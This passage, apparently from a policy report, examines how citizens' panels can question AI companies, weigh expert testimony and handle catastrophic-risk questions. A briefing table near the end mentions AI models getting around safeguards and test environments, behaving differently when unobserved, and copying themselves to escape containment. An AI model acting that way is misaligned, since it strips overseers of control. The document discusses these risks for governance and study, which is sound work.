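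Amodei now wants lawmakers to include embedded evaluators in AI legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. A law could stop a company from withdrawing access if its relationship with the evaluators deteriorated. Who chose the evaluators and who made the final decisions on redactions would matter just as much to a panel.

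### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

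Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors will probably learn things that no system card contains. But their reports go to the board, so a panel in 2027 should not expect to read them unless a company agrees. The panel could reasonably ask each company for the auditor's name, the questions the auditor had to answer, and a summary the auditor has approved.

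### The Belgian request for public experts

The Belgian panel of 2024 considered this problem from the government's side. Members saw an advantage in having knowledge concentrated in a few companies, because these companies can decide quickly and have enough money for research. But they also called monopolies a possible danger to democracy.

Panel members asked for governments to have experts with "an equivalent level of expertise to industry", who would help officials write laws and choose investments. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union records that members wanted these experts to be advisory, neutral, independent and public, and wanted elected politicians to take the decisions and be open about how they used the advice. Members did not want long-running expert committees, which they thought would cause delay. They did not explain whether "public" meant employed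 by the state or working in the open, though both would be useful.

Such experts are hard to find and to keep. Companies can offer higher pay and access to the newest models, and people move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, for example, is chair of the British public research agency ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In the House of Commons letter, the science committee's chair objected that he was taking what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his post at ARIA, which she considered a clear conflict of interest. A government could reduce the problem by paying its experts more and requiring them to wait before joining a developer, though a long wait would put off some good candidates.

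The Belgian members also hoped that several European companies would emerge, so that more people would have the knowledge. But more companies would not necessarily make more of that knowledge public. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence because of competition from other companies.

### What a panel could ask for

The Belgian request was for governments to have expert help, but a panel that meets for six days needs it even more. Such a panel could have its own technical team, a right to request documents, confidential briefings or a public record of companies' refusals. No panel on AI appears to have had any of these in full.

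A technical team would work for the members rather than the convenor. Its staff could trace a claim to its origin, explain what a test result leaves out, and help members write questions that a company cannot easily avoid. Frazier (2026) proposes something close to this in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, for an American council of 100 randomly chosen citizens. After a three-month briefing, members would choose among constitutions for AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the briefing material and analyse how models trained on each constitution performed. But industry experts would help compile the briefing, so the council would need its own people to read it critically.

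METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of the cost. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. At €200,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, that is about €106,000, and many specialists would cost more. The Belgian organisers paid their 60 members at most €19,200 in total. METR was also studying one question at one company, and it had internal data and about fifteen staff interviews to draw on. A panel's team without such access could examine only public information, though it would do so better than the members could alone.

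A right to request documents would give the team more information. The European panel on virtual worlds probably came closest to having one, since its members put written questions to experts, but no company had a duty to answer them. Creating such a right would require a law, and enforcing it would take time and lawyers when companies resisted. The right would also be of little use without staff to read the documents, since a company could send thousands of pages. A government that convenes a panel can take an easier step at once by promising the members any relevant document that it holds and may lawfully share. It could also make answering a panel's questions a condition of selling AI to public bodies.

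Even a parliamentary committee may not get the information it requests from a company. On 27 November 2026 the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

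Byrne's argument would also apply to a citizens' panel, but confidential briefings would cause more problems for a panel than for a committee. Members could not explain their conclusions in public, so readers would have to trust them. Sixty people drawn by lot are also more likely than a few MPs to reveal something by accident, and a company could use a secret briefing to make claims that no critic is present to dispute. It would be safer for the technical team to see the material and tell members whether it supports what the company says in public. At a minimum, the panel should insist on METR's terms, so that it can state in its report that it relied on secret evidence and which recommendations depended on that evidence.

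Publishing refusals takes almost no effort, and any convenor can do it without a law. The exchange between White and Byrne shows why it is worth doing. Anthropic kept its evidence private, but anyone can now read and judge its reasons. But a company may prefer a day of bad publicity to giving an answer. A refusal can also be justified, for instance if the answer would help someone build a weapon.

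A convenor can make refusals more informative by writing to each developer about three months before the first session. The letter should contain no more than ten questions, such as whether the company has a more capable model in internal use and which incidents from the past year it has not made public. For each question, the company could answer, say that it does not know, say that it knows but will not disclose the answer, or name a regulator that already has it. An admission that the company does not know something about a frontier model is valuable evidence, and companies have less reason to hide it if the letter lists it as an acceptable reply.

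The letter should also state what will happen if the company does not answer. Members might decide, for example, to use the most cautious estimate from a credible independent source until the company provides something better. They should make an exception if the technical team has seen the evidence and agrees that publishing it would be dangerous. Without such a rule, a company could benefit from not answering, because members would probably rely on whatever it had chosen to publish.

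## Letting citizens test what they are told

A panel's witnesses will disagree about some of the facts, and its members have to decide whom to believe. They cannot repeat a safety test themselves, but they can ask how a witness knows something, put the same question to someone with different interests, and notice who avoids answering, provided the organisers leave time for it.

### Ways to check testimony

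Roberts and colleagues describe how the Scottish juries on wind farms combined several methods. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first, witnesses gave talks of 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. They answered the remaining questions by email before the second Saturday, when jurors deliberated without the witnesses. Two of the organisers acted as "information officers", who could look up a point in the handbook or a witness's talk if jurors asked, or if a misunderstanding was affecting the discussion.

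Members need to ask their own questions because speakers choose what to put in their talks. They can prepare these questions in small groups before the witness arrives, so that confident members do not ask all of them. "Who ran this test, and what did they leave out?" is a useful question for almost any witness on AI, and it takes no technical knowledge to ask.

Hearing opposing witnesses together also helps members test what they are told. Most of the Scottish witnesses stayed only for their own session, so they could not correct what their opponents said in another. If a developer's employee and a critic appear together, the critic can object immediately, and members can ask whether the two disagree about a fact or about what to do. However, members may be persuaded by the better debater rather than the better evidence.

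Members also need to talk without the expert witnesses present, so that they can admit that they did not understand a talk or did not trust the speaker. However, their mistakes may then go unnoticed, and information officers who work for the organisers have some power to decide what counts as a mistake. On an AI panel, a technical team that works for the members would be a better choice to check for mistakes.

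Written answers are slower than spoken ones but easier to check and quote. They have to arrive before drafting begins, but in the panel on virtual worlds they did not arrive before the first visions were drafted. Members also need a chance to return to a point, because people often think of their best question the next day. Organisers should therefore ask the main witnesses to stay available until the final vote.

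The Oregon panels that review proposals before a public vote start by practising how to judge evidence. Each panel has 24 members and lasts five days. *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation* (Rountree, 2021) examines two panels from 2012, one on private casinos and one on a corporate tax refund. On the first day, facilitators gave members a 45-minute exercise about an imaginary plan to demolish a historic courthouse. Members read a summary of the evidence and listed what makes information reliable, such as neutrality, clarity and being up to date. The lists stayed on the walls, and facilitators reminded members of them throughout the week.

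In the discussions that followed, members judged competing claims mainly by whether anyone could verify them. Rountree sees both benefit and harm in this standard, because it also came to determine what members thought anyone could know. That would be a serious problem for a panel on frontier AI, because outsiders often cannot verify a claim about an unreleased model, and nobody can yet verify a forecast. Members who accepted only verifiable claims would dismiss both a company's promise of new medicines and a scientist's warning of disaster. They could instead keep a separate list of important claims that nobody can check yet, and note what evidence would settle each one.

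### Four days at the AI Fringe

The People's Panel on AI tested testimony by having its members watch industry, officials and critics argue with one another, then discuss what they had heard. The arguments took place at the AI Fringe, a series of public talks and debates in London and elsewhere that accompanied the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set up the panel in six weeks. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits panels by lot, wrote to people on an opt-in list. More than 490 were interested, and the foundation drew 12 of them, aged 22 to 70 and from across England. Connected by Data says the draw also took account of experience with AI, which ranged from complete beginners to people who felt able to explain how it works. Eleven of the 12 took part.

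After a two-hour introduction online, the members spent four days in London with facilitators from Hopkins Van Mil, a firm independent of the Fringe.

| Day | Whom members heard | What else they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 31 October | Nick Clegg of Meta, Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, Nigel Shadbolt, Chloe Smith MP and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation | Discussed everyday uses of AI |
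| Wednesday 1 November | Scientists, and speakers at a session on the public's voice in AI | Tried out ChatGPT and other tools |
| Thursday 2 November | Four experts in a session of their own, and Fringe debates on work and democracy | Watched recordings from the summit and imagined life with AI in 2028 |
| Friday 3 November | Responses from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google and others | Wrote and presented recommendations |

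On the first afternoon, members heard Clegg and the other Fringe speakers, then had an hour to reflect with input from Birhane (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*). This let them compare a company's account with someone else's on the same day. But Birhane, who helped them interpret these first speeches, was an expert from Mozilla, the panel's main funder. Someone without ties to a funder would have been a better choice, and members also needed part of that hour to themselves.

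The next day, panel members tested some of the technology. When they asked ChatGPT who was prime minister, it named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year earlier. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that many members were surprised that the model had no live knowledge. Members also questioned scientists one to one about health, work, creativity and truth. KCESP, the Cambridge centre that ran these conversations, used a 15-minute timer, which some people turned over to keep talking.

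In an article published by JRF, the convenors describe how members moved from fear towards hope as they learned what AI could not do. This is a good reason to let people try the tools, but the effect may not last. Chatbots that search the web have since become common, so anyone reassured that ChatGPT could not report the day's weather was relying on a temporary limit.

Members also challenged the premise of the debate at the session on the public's voice, asking from the floor, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They wanted speakers to start with what is good for society and only then consider the technology. That evening they wrote their own questions, including how people want to work and whether we need school.

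On Thursday the panel members had a session with four experts, none of them from an AI developer. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) names them as Katie Arthur from the government's technology department, Martin Tisné from the funder Luminate, Jack Stilgoe from the research programme Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert from the Institute for the Future of Work.

### Seven recommendations and their reception

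On Friday, according to Davies, Connected by Data's research director, the panel recommended:

1. a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, informed by round tables of researchers, ethicists, civil society and industry
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes, workplaces and communities
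4. a safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund through a tax
5. a continued national conversation about AI, in which the People's Panel would keep a role
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs
7. transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, whose contents investigators could share when something went wrong.

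The flight recorder is the most original of these recommendations and would help reduce the gap between what companies know and what the public knows. Members accepted that companies have intellectual property to protect, but did not want it to prevent an investigation. The other recommendations are broad, and none depends on settling a disputed fact about what AI can do. Members tested speakers' priorities more than their factual claims.

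The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, paid for an independent evaluation of the panel. It also supported the panel and had a seat on its advisory group. The evaluator was there partly to help the organisers adjust during the week, and publicly praised the project on the third day, before the members had written their recommendations. The funder's ties to the panel and the evaluator's role in it make the evaluation less independent than one by an outsider who only observed.

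A facilitator quoted in the AI Fringe's collection of perspectives from the event reported that several members left less afraid and more confident that they could challenge AI that worked against their interests. Facilitators see such changes first-hand, but they also want their work to succeed. One member, Janet, was more specific at a discussion organised by Connected by Data (2024), where she said that members woke at three in the morning and wrote down questions for the next day. When somebody in one session suggested that ordinary citizens could not understand AI, she answered that the panel could still ask what a technology is worth and whether society wants it.

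People who heard the presentation were enthusiastic. One found it "very humbling" to hear members talk about jobs, education and a disabled neighbour while experts got lost in details. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the industry association techUK, said the debate had included plenty from technologists and politicians but not enough from the people. Another listener, who spoke as part of "the tech community", particularly liked the recommendation on work because it was specific. Developers could also easily support it, since the suggested tax would fall on employers in general.

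Praise for the panel is weak evidence of its influence. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit that December and that the panel kept meeting online every month, but it does not report any promise from the government or a company to carry out a recommendation.

### What the design gained and lost

Speakers at a conference usually address colleagues, rivals and journalists, and they may reveal assumptions that they would leave out of a talk for beginners. The members of the People's Panel saw these speakers disagree, and could also notice what none of them mentioned. They listed subjects they had wanted to hear more about, including the power that technologists hold. Such gaps are harder for a panel to notice in a briefing, because it sees only what the organisers have selected.

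But the Fringe's organisers had still chosen most of the speakers the People's Panel heard. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran the Fringe, and one of its directors sat on the panel's advisory group. The Fringe's partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and techUK, along with universities and civil society groups. Members could ask questions from the floor during a debate, but Clegg, unlike a witness before the panel, did not have to answer at length. In the one session where four experts were there for the panel, no company had to defend its claims.

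The other weakness was that the panel met for only four consecutive days. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, had worried that this was too fast for proper deliberation, but she concluded afterwards that the speed had built momentum and trust without sacrificing any principle. This is plausible for a discussion of values, but four consecutive days are too few for a witness to find a missing figure, or for anyone to trace a claim to its source and report back.

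Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. If one person in ten holds a certain view, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes nobody who holds it is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 31 per cent for a panel of 11 and about 0.2 per cent for a panel of 60. Quotas for age or region do not solve this unless the view is correlated with age or region. The opt-in list narrowed the range of views further, because it left out everyone who had never thought of signing up.

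The panel was therefore good at showing experts what they had overlooked, but it could not show what the British public would conclude. A later version could have more members, keep the week at the conference, and add a second weekend a month later, with written answers provided between the two sessions. The conference's organisers could also ask every speaker from a developer to spend half an hour with the panel as a condition of speaking.

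### The interrupted question

The Belgian panel had more members and more time, but members could test what they heard only if moderators let them speak. Petit and Oleart describe a question session after a talk on AI and defence. A member pointed out that speakers often mentioned the war between Russia and Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in its war against the Palestinians. A moderator interrupted the member and called on someone else. The expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

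The moderator may have been short of time or afraid of a quarrel. Still, the question was relevant to the panel's final text, which suggested that AI could help armed forces hit targets more accurately and so avoid collateral damage. The passage gives no example from an actual war. The member had named a case the panel could have used to check this claim, and an expert was in the room to discuss it.

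This rule would have prevented the interruption: a moderator may stop a member who exceeds a time limit that applies to everyone, or who insults somebody, but never because of the member's subject or example. The member should also have the right to one follow-up question. If time runs out, the moderator should write the question down and name a witness to answer it before drafting begins. In Belgium, members of the oversight committee could attend as observers, so one of them could have kept the list of unanswered questions.

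### Signs of testing in a report

A reader who did not attend the panel can first check whether its report has an annex of questions and answers. The annex should include every question, even those that went unanswered, in the members' own words. It should also name who answered each one and give the date, so that readers can tell whether the answer came in time to affect the draft. The contents page of the official report on the Belgian panel lists no such section.

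The report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union covers disagreement better, giving members' reasons for abstaining or voting against. One member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs because it is hard to tell whether the polluter is the user or the developer. Another agreed with the message on human control but abstained because he had little chance to take part in the debate. The report would be even more useful if it included the number of votes on each message. The AI Fringe's chapter on the People's Panel mentions that members did not agree on everything but leaves out what they disagreed about.

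Readers should also try to trace important figures to their source. The Belgian members wrote that AI would probably change the jobs of about 60 per cent of workers and that 7 per cent of jobs would disappear, citing the International Monetary Fund. That is better than no source, but they gave no title or date and did not say which countries the figures cover, so a reader cannot easily check either figure or tell whether it applies to Belgium.

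The most convincing sign that members tested what they were told is a claim they heard and did not accept, with their reasons. The Belgian text has one example. Members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk. They argued that deepfakes can sway voters and destroy reputations, and asked that the EU classify them as high risk.

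## Putting catastrophic-risk questions to a panel

The Belgian members challenged the EU's treatment of deepfakes, a danger that many of them could have encountered online. Panels have said much less about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, including misuse that kills many people and loss of human control over AI. The panels in England, Belgium and Switzerland all touched on it, but none made a recommendation specifically on loss of control.

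### What three panels did with the subject

The People's Panel on AI had the best opportunity to consider catastrophic risk, because it met during the AI Safety Summit. In reviewing the summit, its members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration, the governments' joint statement, acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and that people had compared AI safety with safety in the nuclear and airline industries. According to Davies, they wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". This is the most direct statement on catastrophic risk from any of the three panels, but it concerns AI as a weapon rather than a system that escapes control.

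The panel also drew up red lines, which Davies (2023) lists in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. Members did not want AI to increase inequality or division, undermine equality through profiling, abuse personal data, replace human contact where such contact is best for society, or take over critical roles such as judge and juror. None of the red lines covered a model that its developer cannot shut down. The global governing body the panel recommended could deal with such a model, but members did not give this as a reason for creating it.

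In Belgium, a panel member named Jonny wrote a poem comparing AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom, and the panel put it in the introduction to its text. The panel's eighth key message called for global agreements on AI and cited those on nuclear weapons, the climate and landmines. Members cited the nuclear agreements as a precedent for international cooperation, and did not claim that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They wanted the AI agreements to cover ethics (including basic rules for AI in armed conflict), AI's effect on the climate, and social justice. They also worried that global agreements might slow AI development in Europe to the advantage of other powers.

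The Belgian members came closer to the question of control when they discussed defence. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union records their view that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in war. They could accept a machine's decision if people had intervened at the input stage and checked the data. Such involvement would help establish who is to blame for a mistake, but not do much against a system that works around its instructions, a case that none of the nine key messages covers.

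The Swiss panel is the most puzzling, because 63 per cent of the 734 people the EPFL AI Center surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The table sets the survey's six concerns beside the panel's closest proposals.

| Concern | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposals from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
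| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for work made by humans |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
| Job losses | 59% | Four, including a tax on providers |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | A body to audit ethical compliance |

Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. About 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI (21.3 per cent of answers), and about 17 per cent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers (9.1 per cent of answers). These shares of respondents are estimated from the figures for privacy, which 68 per cent of respondents chose and which made up 36.4 per cent of answers. Yet the panel devoted one of its five issues to work and none to the control of AI.

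In their preamble, the Swiss members called for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions autonomously, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They also thought that AI might be developing too fast for politics. But none of the 20 proposals specifies what the limits should be or who should enforce them. In *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the EPFL AI Center describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", though the last of these fits the preamble better.

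### Panels that came closer to the question

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, organised the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the design. Forty randomly selected people from 21 states met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists.

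However, the organisers used "high risk" to mean something other than catastrophic risk. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* reports that members discussed administrative, health, search and face recognition systems. Members worried about wrong diagnoses, discrimination and invasions of privacy. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. They also agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". These answers are useful on responsibility, but they are little help in deciding whether anyone should build a model that might escape control. A convenor asking about catastrophic risk should avoid the term "high risk" in the remit, since the EU's AI Act also uses it for ordinary applications.

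A more direct example is the AI Risk Inquiry of Project Save the World, a campaigning organisation. *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (Peace Magazine, 2026) reports that members met weekly for five weeks from late October 2025 and promised to study at home before each discussion. Only the final session was public. Their recommendations, published in Peace Magazine as *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations*, called for every internet post to show its origin and for an informed citizens' assembly to address AI's effects on society. Members disagreed about open weights, the practice of publishing a model's numerical parameters so that others can run it. Participants had registered for the inquiry instead of being drawn by lot, and people who join an organisation called Project Save the World probably worry more than most about global dangers.

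No panel chosen by lot appears to have deliberated mainly on loss of control over AI, a pause in its development, or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Convenors therefore know little about what a cross-section of the public would recommend after studying these questions.

### Why members left it out

The remit explains the omission only in the American case, where the organisers chose the four uses. The Belgian organisers asked members what risks they saw, and the Swiss members chose their own issues. An explicit question might still have helped. To test this, a convenor could give two groups the same witnesses and ask only one group to consider catastrophic risk.

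The choice of witnesses probably mattered more. The Belgian list included nobody from an organisation working on AI safety, and loss of control was not among the topics listed for the Swiss speakers. Many Swiss respondents were already worried about uncontrollable AI, so members could raise the subject without an expert, but they may have needed one to explain what a government could do about it, such as licensing developers or requiring a reliable way to shut a model down. Recordings of the talks would show whether anyone mentioned such measures.

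The panels also had little time. Connected by Data estimated that the People's Panel had discussed AI for about six hours by the Thursday. When the Swiss members cut their eight clusters of issues to five, they dropped one as a separate theme. The EPFL AI Center does not name it, and publishing the original eight would show whether it was loss of control. Lack of time explains why members had to leave something out, but not why they left out this subject and kept a proposal to fund sports clubs and scouts.

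Members may also prefer subjects they can judge from experience. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), people find it hard to engage with warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. The English red lines fit this explanation, since most people know something about courts, prejudice and personal data. But organisers can make an unfamiliar subject easier to discuss. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a Brussels citizens' jury on an imaginary AI system that would allocate electricity during a shortage. The organisers used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to help residents discuss it. A panel could give half its members a similar scenario about loss of control and compare the two halves' recommendations.

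It is also possible that members considered catastrophic risk and decided that other harms mattered more. Two larger consultations give this some support. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans about AI's risks, and OpenAI agreed beforehand to respond to the results. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants cared more about good governance than about particular risks. In *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill describe a consultation in which more than 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on statements, most of which participants had written. The five most important topics for participants were privacy, regulation, deepfakes, jobs and education. Conflict and existential risk came up but were not among them.

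However, those participants had not spent days hearing evidence, so their answers can't be treated as a considered view. The Swiss figures also count against this explanation, because if members shared the priorities of the people surveyed, they would have been more likely to drop work than control.

Members may have thought their own country could do little about the danger. Switzerland, for example, can retrain its workers but cannot order an American company to stop training a model. The English and Belgian members both turned to global institutions, which suggests they saw this limit. Together, this limit and the lack of a witness who could propose remedies seem the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it.

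All 40 members had answered the survey, so the EPFL AI Center could publish their answers to the question about uncontrollable AI. If about 25 of them were very worried, the same share as in the wider sample, the omission did not come from an unusually relaxed group. Future organisers could ask members to rank the same list of dangers before and after the panel. For each danger missing from the final text, members could then say whether nobody had raised it, time had run out, they could not judge it, other dangers mattered more, or their government could do nothing about it.

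Experiments within a panel would detect only large effects. If about half of each group supports a proposal, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of *n* people is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). With 30 people in each group, the margin is 25 percentage points. With 500 in each, which could be possible in an online forum, it falls to about 6 points.

### Two opposite charges against developers

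A convenor who puts catastrophic risk on the programme may be told that this is how AI developers themselves frame the subject. Critics may say that talk of extinction advertises AI by making it sound powerful, or that it leads to strict rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. JD Vance, the American vice-president, made the second argument when he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* quotes him alongside Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, who described a drastic shift from evidence-based safety to arguments based on speculation and existential risk.

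Company leaders have helped to spread the warning. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed. The statement proposes no rule that companies would have to follow, so a panel that only endorsed it would not inconvenience developers.

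But other people use the same warning for purposes that developers would not choose. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* cites the risk of extinction to call for a ban on developing superintelligence. A ban would stop companies from building the product that the warning supposedly advertises.

The opposite charge is that companies play down danger so that they can keep building. Critics can point to the AI Fringe's 2023 collection of perspectives, in which industry contributors wrote that existential risks "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence" and that the government should present AI as "an evolutionary tool rather than a revolutionary force". They wanted the government to concentrate on public concerns about present-day AI in order to keep promoting adoption, though they also asked it to make provision for existential risks. A panel that followed this advice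 would discuss chatbots in public services and leave the largest dangers to officials and companies. But when individuals have little influence over a danger, as with nuclear weapons, that is a reason to give the public a say.

Events in 2026 weakened both charges but refuted neither. In September, alongside his pledge on evaluators, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) links the calls to recent hacking incidents involving AI and to a warning from a departing Anthropic employee. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

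The employees' request is hard to explain as advertising, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their companies and hurt their own prospects. The hacking incidents also gave people a concrete reason to worry. But a slowdown could favour large companies if it kept smaller rivals from catching up, and an executive loses little by calling for restraint that depends on everyone else joining in.

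A panel also cannot assume that companies have stopped playing down danger. Seventeen days after Amodei's call, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord that Basu summarized as instructions to press ahead and project optimism. Landemore and Tang offer a more charitable explanation for this inconsistency. They compare the companies to hunters who need one another to catch a stag. Each would prefer to share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead. Similarly, a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but still race because it does not trust its rivals.

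Some warnings come from outside the companies. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes an open letter in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Bengio also has an interest to declare, because he helps to run LawZero, an organisation working on safer AI.

A company may also warn about models it has not built while reassuring people about the one it sells. Panel members cannot tell from its motives how dangerous any of these models is. A convenor should therefore find independent experts to make the case for and against serious danger, and ask companies mainly for evidence they alone hold.

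### How to brief members when experts disagree

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how easily a briefing can influence newcomers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

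Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60 to the 60–80 per cent range. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

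These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, Soares was studying the effect of his own arguments, and there was no comparison group. Still, most members of a citizens' panel would be newcomers, and about an hour with one main speaker was enough to shift the views of more than half of the newcomers at Harvard. A reassuring speaker might be just as effective. Counterarguments from a moderator are therefore a poor substitute for a second expert who believes them.

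Organisers should begin with a range of estimates and explain who gave them. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question. The median answer was 5 per cent, but some much higher answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 per cent. A briefing that includes only one of these averages favours one side. Members also need to know that the survey is three years old and that the estimates are opinions, since there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a probability.

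An expert's estimate also depends on what the question assumes. The Harvard audience had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. A panel considering a new law would need a second estimate from each expert that assumes the law is in force. A fall from 5 to 4 per cent would mean the expert expects the law to reduce the danger only slightly, while a fall to 1 per cent would be a strong argument for the law.

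For background, organisers could use the newest edition of the report that Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) took technical advice from representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD for *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and endorsed no particular policy. Panel members should also hear about Bengio's open letter, because the chair of a neutral report can still have strong views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could help organisers find experts outside the companies. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. Only 9 of the 227 participants with a recorded employer worked at frontier companies. But nearly all participants had at least two years' experience working on AI risk, and people who choose that field may be more worried than other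 researchers. North Americans and Europeans made up 79 per cent of those with a recorded region.

A single percentage does not show members why experts disagree. Members can learn more by asking each expert for the probability of three steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened: developers build AI far more capable than people, people lose control of it, and nobody stops it before it causes a catastrophe. If a worried expert answers 80, 50 and 40 per cent, multiplying these gives a 16 per cent risk of catastrophe. A sceptic's answers of 60, 10 and 10 per cent would give 0.6 per cent. These two experts differ little about whether developers will build such a system, so members should spend most of their time on whether people would lose control of it and whether anyone would stop it in time.

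The briefing could then give the reasons for each answer and the evidence that might change it. In the example below, the worried expert's argument about control comes from Landemore and Tang's account of recent incidents, and the sceptic's comes from a question Kestin asked Soares.

| Step | A worried expert's reason | A sceptic's reason | What might change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build far more capable AI | Models are improving quickly, and companies intend to build it | Chips, electricity or useful data may run short | A long halt in progress, or continued progress despite shortages |
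| People lose control of it | Models have found ways around safeguards and test environments | Models trained on human writing may understand human values better | Tests of whether newer models obey limits when they think nobody is watching |
| Nobody stops it in time | It could act faster than people and copy itself | It would still need computers and power that people can cut off | Realistic exercises in which defenders try to contain an AI system |

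Before the first session, experts should write down what evidence would change their minds, and organisers should show each expert the other's answer. If an expert replies that the evidence already exists, members can ask to see it. If a company holds it, the convenor should include the question in the letter to developers. If an expert cannot name anything that would change their mind, members should know this when they weigh the testimony, although the expert may still be right.

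The order of speakers may also influence members, so half could hear the worried expert first and the other half the sceptic, before everyone hears the two together. Members should privately record their estimate and their confidence in it before the talks, after each talk and after the discussion. If the two halves still differ at the end, the order has probably influenced them, and the organisers should allow more time before the vote.

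Members do not have to agree on a probability to make a recommendation. Each can say how high the risk would have to be before they supported a measure such as a licence or a pause. A member who would want licences at 1 per cent does not need to know whether the risk is 5 or 16 per cent, but one who would support a pause only above 10 per cent does, and should ask the experts more about the steps on which they disagree.

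## Judging whether a panel was steered

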